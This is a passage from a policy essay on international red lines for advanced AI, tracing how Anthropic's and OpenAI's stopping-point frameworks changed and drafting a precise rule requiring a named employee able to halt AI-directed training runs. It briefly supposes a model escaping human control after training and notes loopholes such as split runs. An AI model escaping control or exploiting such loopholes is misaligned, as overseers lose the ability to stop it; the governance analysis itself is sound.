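But the result depends on who runs the test and how hard they try. A developer who asks a few clumsy questions will find little danger, and a rival government will suspect that the developer intended this. Even good-faith testing has left people disagreeing. Anthropic tied its safeguards to capability levels for more than two years. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that, by Anthropic's own account, the policy did not create consensus about how risky various models were, and the risk in biology remained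 especially unclear.

Rules about specific acts are easier to apply. Two examples are "do not publish this model's weights" (the numbers needed to run a copy) and "do not let an AI system start a training run that no person has approved". Whether a company has broken either rule is a yes-or-no question. Such rules come closest to Schelling's simple limits, but they cover only the acts that the drafters thought of. A company could obey all of them and still build something that nobody can control.

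Some proposals fall between the vague and the specific. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses five of them, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But there is no agreed unit for how fast AI is improving AI, so a law of this kind would first have to define one.

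### Stopping points that companies set for themselves

Since 2023, AI developers have published frameworks that describe when they would hold a model back. These are the oldest detailed rules limiting advanced AI, so they are the best available test of durability, although they bind companies rather than states. The table traces two of them.

| Date | Company | Stated stopping point | Clause about others' conduct |
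|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready for the next level of capability | Could loosen the limits in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | No further development of a model whose risk stays "critical" despite safeguards | None |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Much the same | Might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones |
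| April 2025 | OpenAI | Halt development at "critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards | May adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No automatic pause | A separate appendix of commitments related to competitors |

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" as a sign that companies are already putting red lines into practice. Read literally, OpenAI's revised wording requires a halt until the company has specified its safeguards, although it would presumably have to apply them too. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also dropped persuasion from its tracked risks, while the call lists large-scale superhuman persuasion among its possible red lines.

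Anthropic made the larger change. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pausing if it fell short. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. TIME reported that the company still promised to delay development, but only if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the competitor appendix.

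The company's main reason was competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

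This argument from reciprocity is sound as far as it goes. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and none of them had agreed to pause. It seems more likely that Anthropic changed the promise because keeping it would mean giving up more than before, not because its rivals hadn't agreed to pause. Before that, the stopping point had been something like a rule against a weapon that nobody yet wanted to use.

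Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. He also complains that it had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient. In May 2025, for example, shortly before first applying its third level of safeguards to a model, Anthropic excluded some insider threats from that level's security standard.

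He also credits the policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California and New York then put the idea into law. Publishing a framework has therefore proved fairly durable, but the stopping points inside the frameworks have not. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them decide what it contains.

Anthropic at least changed its policy in public and published a dated list of revisions, much as the five states gave notice before leaving the landmine treaty. Outsiders can see what Anthropic gave up, as they could not with the German navy's submarine orders in 1939.

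In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model, although no rule clearly required it to. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company did so to develop new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January. Johnson and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describe a delay to the release, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to the training. The difference matters because a company can use a finished model internally long before releasing it.

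The delay suggests that a developer's restraint may depend more on what its leaders believe than on its written policy, which fits Legro's emphasis on organizational culture. But this is a single case, and the delay was not expensive. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so strategic advantage could explain the delay too. A six-week delay is also weak evidence of whether the company would stop for a year while a rival kept going.

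### Starting vague and sharpening later

Burnham's approach is to agree on principles first and work out standards afterwards. The ozone treaties show that this can work, since the precise protocol followed the general convention by only two years. There may also be little time to get governments to agree. According to Hatz, historians of the early nuclear age found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered plans that would normally have looked extreme, including international control of all dangerous nuclear activities. A broad text signed during such a period would give later negotiators something to build on.

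Waiting for precise wording also has a drawback. *Architecture Without an Architect?* describes an old dilemma in regulating technology: rules are easy to adopt early, when they rest on guesses, but harder to impose later, when more is known. A vague principle lets governments act early without writing their guesses into a treaty.

The same history also supports the opposite view. The postwar plans failed, and the chance for international control passed. AI diplomacy has already changed direction once. A summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 led several countries to set up AI safety institutes. By 2025, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* recounts, the British and American institutes had new names, and the Paris summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title.

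The comparison with ozone also has limits, because the chemicals that damage the ozone layer stayed the same while diplomats refined the rules, but AI systems keep changing. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, as Burnham read it to the committee, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. A government that has signed a vague principle can also say that it has already acted. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set a deadline to prevent delay, but with less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement it asked for.

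Starting with a vague text seems reasonable if it also sets a date for a second, more precise one and assigns responsibility for writing the test. Without these provisions, signatories have little reason to return to the question, especially those that expect a precise rule to limit them.

### One rule, rewritten

The British principle shows what sharpening would involve. The vague version is "humans must always retain control over AI systems". A specific version might read:

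*No developer may begin a training run of more than 10^25 operations in which an AI system chooses the data, the code or the settings, unless a named employee has approved the run in writing. That employee must be able to stop the run, and must have shown this in a test within the previous 30 days. The limit of 10^25 halves every eight months. International inspectors may read the records of any such run and enter the data center on 24 hours' notice.*

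| Vague wording | Replacement | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| "Humans" | A named employee | Somebody is responsible |
| "Retain control" | Can stop the run, and has recently shown it | A test that a developer passes or fails |
| "AI systems" | Large training runs that AI helps to direct | The developer knows beforehand whether the rule applies |
| "Always" | A limit that halves every eight months | The rule roughly keeps up with cheaper training |
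| Nothing on checking | Records and inspections | Other states can see violations |

In the repeated game, these changes would make each side less likely to mistake lawful conduct for a violation, and would make secret violations harder. But the new rule covers far less than the old one. It does nothing about a model that escapes human control after training, and a company would comply even if its employee approved every run without reading the plans. Each condition is also a possible loophole, as in the law on mercenaries. A developer could split one large run into several small ones unless the drafters added a clause to prevent it. The limit would also shrink to about 3 × 10^23 operations after 40 months, low enough to cover many small companies and become a burden.

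The United States would probably refuse to sign, since it already opposes new international bodies for AI and this rule would require one. China has endorsed human control in general terms, but it would be less likely to accept foreign inspectors in its data centers. It might also see the limit as a way to preserve an American lead. According to Hatz, one of the studies in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the postwar plan for international control of nuclear technology for a similar reason. In both the United States and China, companies that already let AI direct much of their research would lobby against the rule. States without large data centers could sign without giving anything up, so the treaty might still attract many members.
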